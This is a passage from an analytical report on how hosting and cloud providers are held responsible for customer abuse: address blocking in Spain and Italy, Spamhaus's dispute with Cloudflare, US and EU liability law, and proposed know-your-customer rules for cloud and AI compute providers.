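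Some smaller providers have reacted differently from Cloudflare. Vercel, which hosts web applications, complained publicly in 2025 that Spanish networks were blocking its shared addresses indiscriminately. LaLiga now lists it, along with Akamai, CDN77, Scaleway and others, among the companies that help identify and switch off illegal streams quickly, so that no address needs blocking. This fits the model, since a company with fewer customers has more to fear from a block, but Vercel might have cooperated anyway. Size does not fully explain cooperation, because LaLiga also counts Google and Amazon as cooperative.

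### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy automated the process with a platform called Piracy Shield, which AGCOM, the communications regulator, supervises. Rights holders enter addresses and domains into the platform, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes.

In June 2025 the platform was blocking 10,918 addresses and 18,849 domains, according to a study Antonio Prado describes for RIPE Labs. The researchers searched large records of domain lookups for other domains on the same addresses, and found 6,712 that were completely cut off and 402 that were partly affected. They checked these one by one and found hundreds of ordinary websites with no connection to streaming.

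That is roughly 0.7 affected domains per blocked address, compared with about 75 in Spain. The studies used different lists of domains, but most of the gap probably comes from the few Cloudflare addresses that dominate the Spanish figures. An Italian block can still be serious for the sites it affects, because it may continue after the match ends.

APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) also raises doubts about whether the blocking was necessary. It reports that nearly 77% of the blocked addresses were inside the European Union, where rights holders could have taken the operators or their hosts to court. AGCOM later reversed some blocks, many of them at the French host OVH, which suggests that those blocks had affected shared servers. Some streamers appear to have escaped by moving to addresses that the platform had not blocked.

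In January 2026 AGCOM fined Cloudflare for failing to apply Piracy Shield's blocks to its own services, including its public DNS resolver, which many people use to look up domain names. A fine avoids the main weakness of address blocking because the provider pays and its other customers stay online. In the model, a fine adds a penalty for continuing to tolerate misuse, whatever the value of *p*. It works only if the regulator can collect the money and the provider considers the country worth staying in.

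### Spamhaus and Cloudflare

Like the football leagues, Spamhaus has complained about Cloudflare. Its *Too big to care?* (July 2024) criticised the company's handling of abuse and urged it to review its policies. Cloudflare had helped Spamhaus survive the attack of 2013, but by 2024 Spamhaus' main blocklist had 1,201 unresolved listings against the company. Spamhaus had also found that many websites openly advertising bulletproof hosting used Cloudflare, and that criminals moved domains to Cloudflare after Spamhaus had listed them, to hide the servers behind those domains. About a tenth of the domains on Spamhaus' separate domain blocklist used Cloudflare's name servers.

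Cloudflare's share of the bad domains, about a tenth, may be no more than its size would predict. Associated Press puts its share of the world's internet traffic at nearly 20%, though share of traffic is only a rough guide to share of domains. The unresolved listings are better evidence because they concern what the company did after Spamhaus told it about a problem, although Spamhaus decides what counts as resolved.

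Cloudflare's general answer is that it often relays content without hosting it. Its *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024 explains that its abuse processes differ by service. Cloudflare can remove content that it stores for a customer. When it only relays and protects a site, the content sits on another company's server, and Cloudflare passes complaints to that company. Dropping the customer would leave the content online at its original address.

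A phishing site behind Cloudflare is harder to trace, because outsiders see only Cloudflare's address. Cloudflare forwards complaints to the site's host, which works if the host is honest. A bulletproof host will ignore the complaint, while Cloudflare continues to hide and protect the site. Spamhaus cannot easily escalate by listing Cloudflare's shared addresses, because that would block far more lawful sites than criminal ones. Criminals can also rent capacity from the large clouds through resellers such as Funnull, which the US later sanctioned. A complaint to the cloud provider then has to pass through another company to reach the customer.

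### What happened when infrastructure firms acted together

Kiwi Farms was a forum whose members organised harassment of people they disliked. On 22 August 2022, a campaign began to persuade the companies that kept it online to drop it. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) used the case to measure what companies can achieve by withdrawing service together. They collected 10.1 million public posts from the forum and 4.6 million from its main competitor, Lolcow Farm, up to the end of 2022, and tracked web traffic and activity on Telegram.

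The forum had survived earlier attempts. One domain registrar had given it 14 days to find a replacement, and it stayed online throughout. This campaign was larger, and a day after it started, a heavy attack with junk traffic hit the forum while Cloudflare was still protecting it. Prince first defended keeping the forum as a customer, then blocked it on 3 September, saying there was an immediate threat to people's lives. Other firms also withdrew, and the forum kept going down for several weeks.

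It recovered by routing through other networks and was stable again from October. Some activity had moved to Telegram in the meantime, but users soon returned. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson found that posts, active users and traffic ended up at about half their former level. Most of those who left were casual visitors, while many core members stayed.

Halving a harassment forum is a substantial effect, and it lasted longer than the outages, but its cause is less clear. The firms withdrew service while attackers were flooding the site and newspapers were writing about it, so the study cannot separate these effects. Its data also end only a few months after the campaign began. It does show that several large companies acting together could not remove a site whose owner was determined to keep it running. Recovery is easier for a forum, whose members only need to remember its name, than it was for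 McColo's customers, who had to rebuild their botnets.

### Should size protect a provider?

Spamhaus and LaLiga have a strong argument about fairness. If a very large provider can ignore complaints that would get a small host blocked, abusers have a good reason to move to it. Tebas accuses Cloudflare of using its customers as "a digital shield". Cloudflare also chose to have customers share addresses, which is why blocking one can take down so many innocent sites. It could put customers who attract repeated complaints on separate addresses, so that a block would affect only them. The EU's intellectual property office has recommended leaving shared addresses out of blocking orders. That would spare innocent sites, but if providers had no other duty to act, it would also give pirates a reason to move to shared addresses.

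The case for acting only on legal orders rests partly on Cloudflare's comparison of its security services to a telephone line, which a phone company does not cut off because of what a customer says on it. If a firm withdraws protection from a site, an attack may take the site offline, and the firm has in effect let the attackers decide whether it stays up. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, has also said that after the company dropped one extremist site in 2017 and another in 2019, authoritarian governments asked it to drop human rights organisations. A provider that gives in to pressure, the argument goes, will find it hard to refuse the next demand.

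But a legal order is a weak safeguard by itself. Roskomnadzor had a court's ban on Telegram when it asked Amazon for help, and LaLiga has the Barcelona judgment. In *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2025), the Spanish government defends the blocks on the ground that the networks are carrying out a court's decision. A global provider that promises to obey the law still has to decide whose courts to obey, and whether an order from one country should remove a site everywhere. LaLiga complains that Cloudflare refuses to block some of the illegal streams outside Spain.

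The Spanish case suggests that an order's terms and recipient matter more than whether a court issues one at all. An order telling Cloudflare to stop serving one named site would not affect the other sites at the same address. The Spanish order went to access networks, which could block only the whole address. It also let the claimants extend the list themselves, and the court issued it without hearing from the people it would cut off. Those who want large providers to answer for abuse could accept stricter rules on all of these points and lose very little, provided that the provider then had to comply. Cloudflare's critics doubt that it would comply, so some rights holders have tried to make providers liable for their customers' infringement instead.

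## Lawsuits against providers up to 2026

Rights holders who sue a provider for its customers' infringement rely on secondary liability, which makes one person responsible for another's wrong. A customer who sells fake handbags is directly liable but is often anonymous or abroad, while the provider can usually be found and has money to pay damages. The rights holder can ask for damages or for an injunction, a court order that can require the provider to stop serving the customer.

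The main difficulty in suing a provider is proving its state of mind. The usual evidence of knowledge is an abuse notice. A provider has actual knowledge if it knows of specific violations, and constructive knowledge if it should have known of them. Intent is harder to prove, because the provider must have wanted its service to be used for the wrongful act. American tort law sometimes infers intent when a person goes ahead knowing that harm is practically certain, so a victim with many ignored notices may hope to prove both knowledge and intent. US courts have become much less willing to infer intent from knowledge in this way.

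### Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc

Akanoc Solutions rented out servers in San Jose, California, to customers who included Chinese sellers of counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods. Steven Chen ran both Akanoc and its sister company, Managed Solutions Group (MSG), which owned most of the hardware. Louis Vuitton sent the companies many letters naming the sellers' websites. Chen testified that his companies often forwarded the letters to the customers but at times ignored them, according to *Louis Vuitton Malletier, S.A. v. Akanoc Solutions, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2010).

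The jury found that Akanoc, MSG and Chen had wilfully contributed to the infringement of 13 trademarks and two copyrights. It also denied them the "safe harbour" of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that protects providers from certain copyright claims if they meet conditions such as having a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts.

The jury awarded $10.5m for the trademarks and $300,000 for the copyrights against each of the three defendants, $32.4m in all. The trial judge threw out the verdict against MSG, which reduced the total to $21.6m. In September 2011 the appeal court upheld the liability of Akanoc and Chen but ruled that they owed a single award between them, which reduced the total to $10.8m.

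Akanoc argued that its customers' websites, not its hosting, were the means of infringement. The appeal judges replied that websites cannot exist without servers and that Akanoc controlled the "master switch", as Goldman (2011) reports in *Ninth Circuit Upholds Web Host’s Liability for Counterfeiting Retailers*. MSG escaped liability because Louis Vuitton had not shown that MSG had any reasonable means of withdrawing service. The National Law Review explains that MSG did not operate the servers. Chen controlled both companies, but only the one that operated the servers had to pay. A host that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its hardware in a separate company.

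The sellers were in China and took no part in the case. The defendants argued that the court had no jurisdiction over the sellers, but the trial judge said it needed jurisdiction only over the defendants, who worked in San Jose. He also granted a permanent injunction, after Louis Vuitton argued that the defendants could "disable, unplug and terminate" offending customers but would not do so unless ordered.

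Goldman, a law professor who disliked most of the rulings, nevertheless concluded that a host that fails to act promptly on such notices does so "at extreme peril". The model used earlier suggests why. Suppose the ordinary host in that example had nothing to fear from blocking, but faced a yearly chance *r* of having to pay damages *D*. It would tighten its controls when

*r* × *D* > *A* + *C*

where *A* is its revenue from abusers and *C* the cost of controls, together $0.5m. If *D* is $10.8m, a yearly risk of about 5% is enough.

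### Twitter v. Taamneh

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little about it.

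The Court's test required that someone the defendant helped had committed a wrongful act that caused injury, that the defendant was generally aware of its role in something illegal, and that it knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act. All nine justices rejected the relatives' case because it met the first two requirements but not the third. ISIS had used the services in the same way as everyone else, and the relatives did not claim that it had used them to plan the attack. The companies had merely failed to act, and a defendant who gave little help is liable only if there is strong evidence of a guilty mind.

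Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, added that the relatives had identified no legal duty for providers to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illicit ends. He noted that legislatures that wanted providers to remove content had apparently passed statutes requiring it. He compared the platforms to phone and internet companies, a comparison that would also cover most web hosts.

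Thomas left open the possibility that a provider might be liable if it supplied a routine service in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that selling it to terrorists amounted to helping them. He cited a drug distributor that had mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation. A bulletproof host could well fall within the first exception. Twitter was protected because it treated its users at arm's length, whereas MaxiDed charged customers extra for permission to abuse its servers. But a victim would still have to connect the server to the particular crime that hurt them.

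### Cox v. Sony

Sony and other music companies had more specific evidence against Cox, which sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox's policy was to send warnings, then suspend the account, and consider terminating it after 13 notices.

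Sony and Cox disagreed about how serious this policy was. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury sided with Sony and awarded $1bn, or about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court ordered a new assessment of damages but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept providing internet service to people it knew were infringing.

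The Supreme Court heard the case on 1 December 2025 and ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

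- The provider induced the infringement, for example by marketing its service as a tool for piracy.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither, since it had told subscribers not to infringe and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable, however many notices it had received.

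Sony objected that this would make the DMCA's safe harbour pointless, because Congress would have had little reason to protect providers that terminate repeat infringers if those that kept them faced no liability. Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable. It also expressly provides that failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against a provider's defence that it did not infringe.

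Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule much too narrow. Under it, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection to a company that it knew ran a website containing nothing but pirated material. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, but Sony's claim would still have failed because each notice identified a connection rather than the person using it. Some connections served whole hospitals or regional internet companies with thousands of customers.

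### What remains of the duty to cut off repeat offenders

For companies that only sell internet access, US copyright law now contains almost no such duty. They must still have a termination policy to qualify for the safe harbour, but few of them will need that protection. Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing under this rule. Sotomayor observed that it would not protect a provider that seeks out pirates as customers either, since such a provider cannot reasonably claim to have enforced a termination policy against them.

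The position of web hosts is less clear. Thomas stressed how little an access company knows about what its subscribers do. A host, by contrast, stores the material and can often remove one website without disturbing another, so Sotomayor's concern about the hospital is weaker for hosts. But the majority's rule applies to "the provider of a service" and depends on intent, not on how much the provider can see or control. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the decision seems to reject a test that appeal courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. The copyright verdict against Akanoc rested on that test.

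The Cox opinion interprets the Copyright Act, but only $300,000 of the $10.8m in damages against Akanoc was for copyright infringement. The other 97% was for trademark infringement. A host that ignores a luxury brand's letters therefore still runs a real risk, though it can now argue that trademark law should follow the reasoning in Cox.

Copyright owners can also still sue for vicarious liability, which applies when a company could have supervised the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. The appeals court had rejected this claim against Cox because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. A host that charges more for tolerating abuse could not easily make the same defense. If it also advertises that it ignores complaints, it may be liable for inducing infringement. The Supreme Court's decision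 therefore protects careless providers, and probably many knowingly tolerant ones, much better than it protects bulletproof hosts.

### Europe's conditional immunity

In the European Union, hosts must deal with notices about content whether or not they could be liable for it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) exempts a host from liability for what a customer stores, as long as the host does not know it is illegal and quickly removes or blocks it on finding out. For damages claims, the host also loses the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality obvious. Whether a host that loses the exemption is liable depends on national law. The Act does not require hosts to monitor everything their customers store.

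Every host must have an electronic procedure for notices, which works as follows.

1. Someone reports the material, explains why it is illegal and gives its exact location, normally a web address. The sender usually has to give a name and email address too.
2. The host confirms receipt and makes a timely decision.
3. If a diligent host could recognise the illegality from the notice without detailed legal analysis, the host counts as knowing about it and can lose its exemption by doing nothing.
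4. The host tells the sender what it has decided, and gives the customer reasons for any restriction.

A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must also inform the authorities. Regulators can fine a company that breaches these duties up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover, so hosts have a financial reason to read complaints even if no victim has won a lawsuit.

The rule on repeat offenders covers far fewer companies. According to legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, providers must warn users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content" and then suspend them for a reasonable period. This binds only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which spread users' material to the public. The table of contents published by EMR (2022) lists the rule in the section on platforms, which also exempts micro and small enterprises, and lists the notice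 procedure under the duties of all hosts. Under the Act's recitals, a cloud or web host serving as infrastructure for someone else's website is not itself a platform.

An ordinary web host must therefore deal with each phishing notice, but the suspension rule does not require it to close the account of a customer who puts up a new phishing site every week. The host may learn so much about that customer that its exemption is in doubt, but that risk is a weaker incentive than an express duty.

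### Misuse that leaves nothing to take down

The notice procedure works well for a phishing page, which a victim can find and the host can delete, but less well for the misuse of raw computing power. If a customer rents 200 servers to guess the passwords of a company's staff, the company sees login attempts from 200 addresses but cannot point to an illegal file. The software may be an ordinary security-testing tool, and the host has to switch off the machines to stop the attack.

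The Act's definition of illegal content includes information that is illegal because of an activity it relates to, and its exemption for hosts applies only if they do not know of illegal activity. A detailed complaint about the attack might therefore count under the Act. But if a customer uses rented chips to train an AI model to write fraudulent messages, there may be no attack traffic for outsiders to report. The host is then best placed to notice the misuse, but the Act does not require it to look for it.

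### Providers within reach and out of reach

Lawsuits work best against a company like Akanoc, whose servers and owner were in the court's district, but even then the type of victim matters. American law lets copyright and trademark owners claim statutory damages without proving a loss, up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement. The marketing firm that sued Spamhaus had no such entitlement and ended up with $3. Someone who lost $2,000 to a phishing site would have to prove the loss and the host's responsibility for it, and would probably spend more than $2,000 trying. This may be why a luxury brand and the music industry brought the leading cases against providers.

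A foreign provider can contest the court's jurisdiction, but it may lose. A Japanese film producer sued the operators of a video-hosting site based in Hong Kong, and a US trial court dismissed the case, finding that they had not aimed the site at Americans. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Will Co., Ltd. v. Ka Lee* reports that the appeal court reversed the dismissal. The suit could then continue, but a plaintiff who wins must still find assets in the United States or persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. In the model, *D* is only what the plaintiff can collect, so it may be close to zero for a host with no assets within reach.

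Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act*, note that the EU law also claims significant jurisdiction over companies based outside the EU. A host outside the EU that offers its services there must appoint a legal representative in a member state, whom the authorities can hold liable if the host breaks the rules. Foreign companies that want to keep European customers will probably comply, but a bulletproof host is unlikely to appoint anyone.

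A plaintiff can then turn to the host's suppliers, but is unlikely to win damages from them. After Taamneh and Cox, knowing about the abuse is rarely enough to make a supplier liable, and one that leases equipment to a reseller can argue, as MSG did, that it could not cut off the end customer. Sotomayor's reasoning about regional internet companies would also help such a supplier, because a reseller similarly stands between it and the abuser. A court order to disconnect the host is more promising. The FTC obtained one against Pricewert's suppliers without having to show that they had done anything wrong, but the FTC is a government agency, not a private victim.

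Victims who sue in American courts are most likely to win against the providers that are hardest to collect from. Bulletproof hosts come closest to having the intent that the Supreme Court now requires, but they tend to keep their money out of reach and hide their owners' names. Large lawful providers could pay almost any judgment, but they can usually defend themselves by showing that they treated the abuser like any other customer. Suing the abuser directly would avoid the need to prove secondary liability, but the victim needs the abuser's name, and many providers have never checked who their customers are.

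## 2021–2025: attempts to make clouds identify their customers

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Donald Trump signed an order intended to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. *Executive Order 13984* (2021) describes foreign attackers who rent American servers to steal data or target critical infrastructure, then move to new servers and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain records through the courts. Foreign resellers make it easier for them to get servers and avoid detection. The order does not mention false names, but a provider can't detect them if it never checks. O'Brien (2021), then Trump's national security adviser, called the lack of verification a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

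The order gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to propose a rule, and Commerce missed that deadline by two and a half years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposal Commerce published on 29 January, summarises 21 comments on an earlier notice. Providers told Commerce that they had no standard set of questions for new customers, but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. By then, President Joe Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, had also told Commerce to make foreign resellers check their customers and to collect reports on foreigners who used American clouds to train large AI models.

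### The proposed rule of January 2024

The rule covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software of their choice. This included virtual and dedicated servers, and even free trials. The law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the rule would also cover content delivery networks and proxy services. It would therefore probably have applied to Cloudflare, which treats relaying a site as different from hosting it.

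*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, reproduces the rule's text. The rule would have required each American provider to write and follow a customer identification programme.

1. The provider finds out whether the customer is American, and whether everyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it is too. If they all are, the remaining steps don't apply.
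2. It asks foreign customers and owners for their name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, and records the internet addresses from which they manage the account.
3. It checks this information against documents or by other means, until it has "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer.
4. If the checks fail, it follows its own written policy on when to refuse, restrict or close an account.
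5. It keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

The first step would have required providers to look past American companies to their owners. The bulletproof host in Arnold's account that bought its connections through American shell companies would have had to name its foreign owners or lie about them. But it would also have affected honest Americans, because providers would have had to make reasonable efforts to identify anyone who claimed to be American. In practice, they would have had to check almost everyone.

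Providers would have reported to Commerce every year, including on how many foreign accounts they had not verified. The maximum civil penalty per violation was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. Two $250,000 penalties would cost the ordinary host in the earlier model as much as a year of tighter controls, including lost revenue from abusers.

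The rules on resellers were stricter. An American provider had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own customer identification programme. If evidence showed that a reseller had no such programme, or was not trying in good faith to prevent attacks, the provider had to take steps to close the account. It had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. This could have put real pressure on a company like MaxiDed, although MaxiDed's merchants might simply have posed as ordinary customers.

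The rule also required a report within 15 days when a provider knew of a transaction that could let a foreigner train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce planned to define these models in separate technical rules. The report would identify the customer and give the expected dates, the type of chip and the estimated number of calculations. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to look. In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model.

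### Special measures

Section 7.307 of the proposed rule would have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict access to American servers for a foreign person who showed a pattern of using them for attacks or selling them to attackers. The Secretary could also have restricted access for a whole country if a significant number of people there did either. American providers would then have had to refuse accounts to that person, or to anyone located in that country, or accept them only on conditions.

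Like an escalation listing, this could harm innocent neighbours, but it had safeguards that private blocklists lack. The Secretary had to consult other departments, publish reasons, and consider the harm to legitimate business and the cost to American providers. Each measure would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have 180 days to comply, so without an extension a measure would bind them for only about six months.

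The power closely follows one that the Treasury has over foreign banks. Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the Treasury can find that a foreign bank or country is of "primary money laundering concern". It can then require American banks to keep extra records on the bank or, at most, to close its correspondent accounts, which it uses to make payments in dollars. The cloud rule also borrowed the wording, referring to persons "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern".

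Losing the ability to make dollar payments threatens a bank much more than losing American servers threatens a reseller. The bank loses business with customers all over the world and has no good substitute for dollars, while the reseller can offer German or Singaporean servers. A ban that takes six months to apply would hardly affect an attacker who replaces servers within minutes. The power would have been most useful against established resellers that depended on American clouds and had lawful customers to lose.

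### What happened to the rule

The rule appears to have remained pending, with no final version or formal withdrawal. AGORA lists it as proposed and not enacted, but AGORA's copy of the text dates from March 2025, so the listing is weak evidence of the rule's status in late 2026.

Part of the rule has lost its legal basis. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training and to make resellers check their customers. His own 2021 order remained in place. In March 2026, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued the national emergency behind that order and still listed it among the steps taken. Commerce could therefore still complete the identity checks, and the chip rule of November 2026 contains its own customer checks.

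### Checking only the largest AI customers

While Commerce was still drafting, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed much narrower checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They were concerned that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also wanted to close a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud.

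Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because they thought it would drive customers away from American clouds and encourage China to build its own. They also saw an advantage in renting, since cloud providers already know how much computing each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time, while the United States cannot recall exported chips.

Their scheme would apply only above a threshold, initially the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the most capable. A provider can estimate this from its bills without looking at the customer's code or data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The customer can have performed at most

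10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The figure is an upper limit, because chips are rarely fully busy and some of the work goes into experiments before the final training run. Egan and Heim say these experiments may bring a developer's total use to two to four times what the final run needs.

Under the proposal, customers would receive warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before crossing it, they would have to disclose their owners, directors and general purpose. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government, such as those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern, and refuse service where the rules required it. Few customers would be affected. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50m, and anyone placing an order of that size already has to negotiate with a sales team.

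This threshold would have done nothing about ordinary abuse, since a phishing site can run on a $25 virtual server. Egan and Heim therefore suggested combining their scheme with light checks on all customers under the 2021 order.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further and described four roles that compute providers could play in regulating frontier AI. It compared providers to airlines and banks, which already check customers on governments' behalf.

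| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect customers' models and data from theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their use of computing | High; providers already keep many such records |
| Verifier | Check who customers are, what kind of work they run and how much computing it uses | Likely for large jobs, but checking the training data would require access to it |
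| Enforcer | Limit or refuse service to customers who break the rules | High for whole accounts; not yet possible for individual models |

Unlike a record keeper, a verifier tests what a customer says. Suppose a developer claims to be training several small models, which it need not report to the government. A record keeper stores the usage figures in case somebody asks for them later, while a verifier compares them with the developer's account and flags any mismatch. Commerce's proposal mainly made providers record keepers, though they also had to verify customers' identities. Heim and colleagues wanted to add American customers above the threshold, along with checks on their work and powers to stop it.

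In the last two roles, some clouds would be checking developers with whom they have close ties. Heim and colleagues mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's links with Anthropic, and argue that the rules should also cover computing that a company uses itself. That would close one loophole, but a cloud would still have a strong reason to believe a partner's explanation. In the earlier model, *A*, the revenue that a provider gives up by acting, could be tens of millions of dollars from one customer.

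Egan and Heim expected their proposed threshold to cover only a handful of models in 2023, and more as training runs grew. Heim and colleagues built their scheme around Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked, and described their paper as a conceptual model rather than a policy ready to implement.

### Objections

Most commenters on Commerce's earlier notice expected substantial costs. In April 2024 the trade association i2Coalition (2024) said it had "grave concerns" about the full proposal. It predicted harm to a wide range of internet companies, to users who value privacy and ultimately to national security. Its members would have had to pay for the checks, but concern about the cost to small providers is reasonable. A $10 check would take 40% of the first month's revenue from a $25-a-month server, but a negligible share of the revenue from a $50m training run.

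Commerce tried to limit the burden by letting providers adapt their programmes to their size and risks, and by letting small resellers adopt their supplier's programme. But each company would still have had to certify its programme every year. Such duties can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that financial institutions spent $40.7bn on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022. That figure covers much more than identity checks, so it is not an estimate of what clouds would pay.

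Privacy is harder to protect under the broad rule than under the narrow one. Most customers above the narrow rule's high threshold are companies, and the provider needs little personal information beyond the names of their owners and directors. Under Commerce's rule, a foreign journalist renting a cheap server would have had to hand over a name, home address and payment details. The rule required providers to keep these records secure and restrict access to them, but collecting them would still have created a risk of theft. Commerce said it had tried to respect privacy laws such as the EU's. Heim and colleagues favoured customer checks but warned that some measures then under consideration might be too broad.

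Some commenters thought the checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. Suppose 10,000 people apply for servers, 100 of them are abusers, and a fairly good check stops 60% of the abusers but wrongly turns away 2% of the honest applicants. The provider stops 60 abusers and loses 198 honest customers. The other 40 abusers get verified accounts, which may attract less suspicion. The check helps if the 60 give up, but less if they try again with better documents.

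The address-leasing firm IPXO had a similar experience when it tightened its checks in 2023. It rejected more applicants, and abusers turned to hijacking addresses that nobody was leasing. Banks have struggled with shell companies that hide their real owners. Egan and Heim hoped that an American register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Clouds therefore cannot rely on the register to identify the owners of American shell companies.

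Checking documents does little to stop the misuse of stolen accounts. If an attacker takes over the account of a dentist in Ohio, the provider's records will still correctly identify the dentist. The IP addresses recorded at login may reveal the takeover, but only if someone examines them. To catch this kind of abuse, a provider has to monitor its accounts for a sudden increase in servers or a burst of attack traffic.

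Customers could also move abroad. Commenters warned Commerce that the threat of special measures alone might drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim accepted that a purely American scheme would weaken over time, and Heim and colleagues thought success depended on other countries adopting similar rules. The problem is worse for ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies offer, than for large groups of AI chips. But forcing attackers to move to small foreign hosts would have some value, because they would be easier to block there.

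Banking history also suggests that identity rules achieve little until regulators enforce them. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, for example by splitting payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. AI developers could similarly split work across providers. This is good evidence that penalties make companies file reports, but it doesn't show how much money laundering the reports prevented, which matters more for clouds.

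### Knowing a customer and stopping misuse

The main part of Commerce's rule would have required providers to identify their customers, but not to close an account when complaints of misuse arrived. A provider could have checked a phisher's passport, filed a copy and gone on renting him servers. The records would have helped the police find him afterwards, and some abusers would have stayed away rather than give their names.

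The rule also let a provider ask Commerce for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran an "abuse deterrence programme", an option that came closer to a duty to stop misuse. The provider would have to define warning signs, watch for them and respond, for instance by contacting the customer or suspending the account. Senior managers would have to oversee the programme, and Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with the police and exchanged information with other cloud providers. But Commerce would judge the quality of the provider's procedures, not whether abuse fell. The rule also allowed a provider to decide that some warning signs needed no response.

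Some commenters on the earlier notice opposed any exemptions because they wanted every provider to verify its customers. They had a point, since a provider that removes abusers without identifying them may soon serve them again under other names. But a careless host probably gains more from monitoring than from collecting passports, because monitoring also catches stolen accounts and customers with convincing false documents. A host that knowingly tolerates abuse could pass either test on paper while keeping its worst customers, unless Commerce examined how it handled actual complaints.

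Identity records could give victims the name they need to sue the abuser directly. But the rule limited access to the records, so a victim would normally need a court order to get the name, and an abuser in another country might still be out of reach.

Neither duty would have applied to a bulletproof host based abroad and run by foreigners. Commerce could have pressured such a host only through the host's American suppliers, by making them check it as a reseller or by ordering them to refuse it service.

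## 2025–2026: sanctions and seizures against hosting companies

Commerce's cloud rule seems never to have taken effect, but governments could already make suppliers refuse a particular host by placing it on a sanctions list. Between February 2025 and July 2026, the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union sanctioned at least six businesses that they accused of renting infrastructure to criminals or to people carrying out attacks for Russia. In 2026, police also raided two hosting operations, including one that investigators suspect of keeping a sanctioned host online.

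### What a designation does

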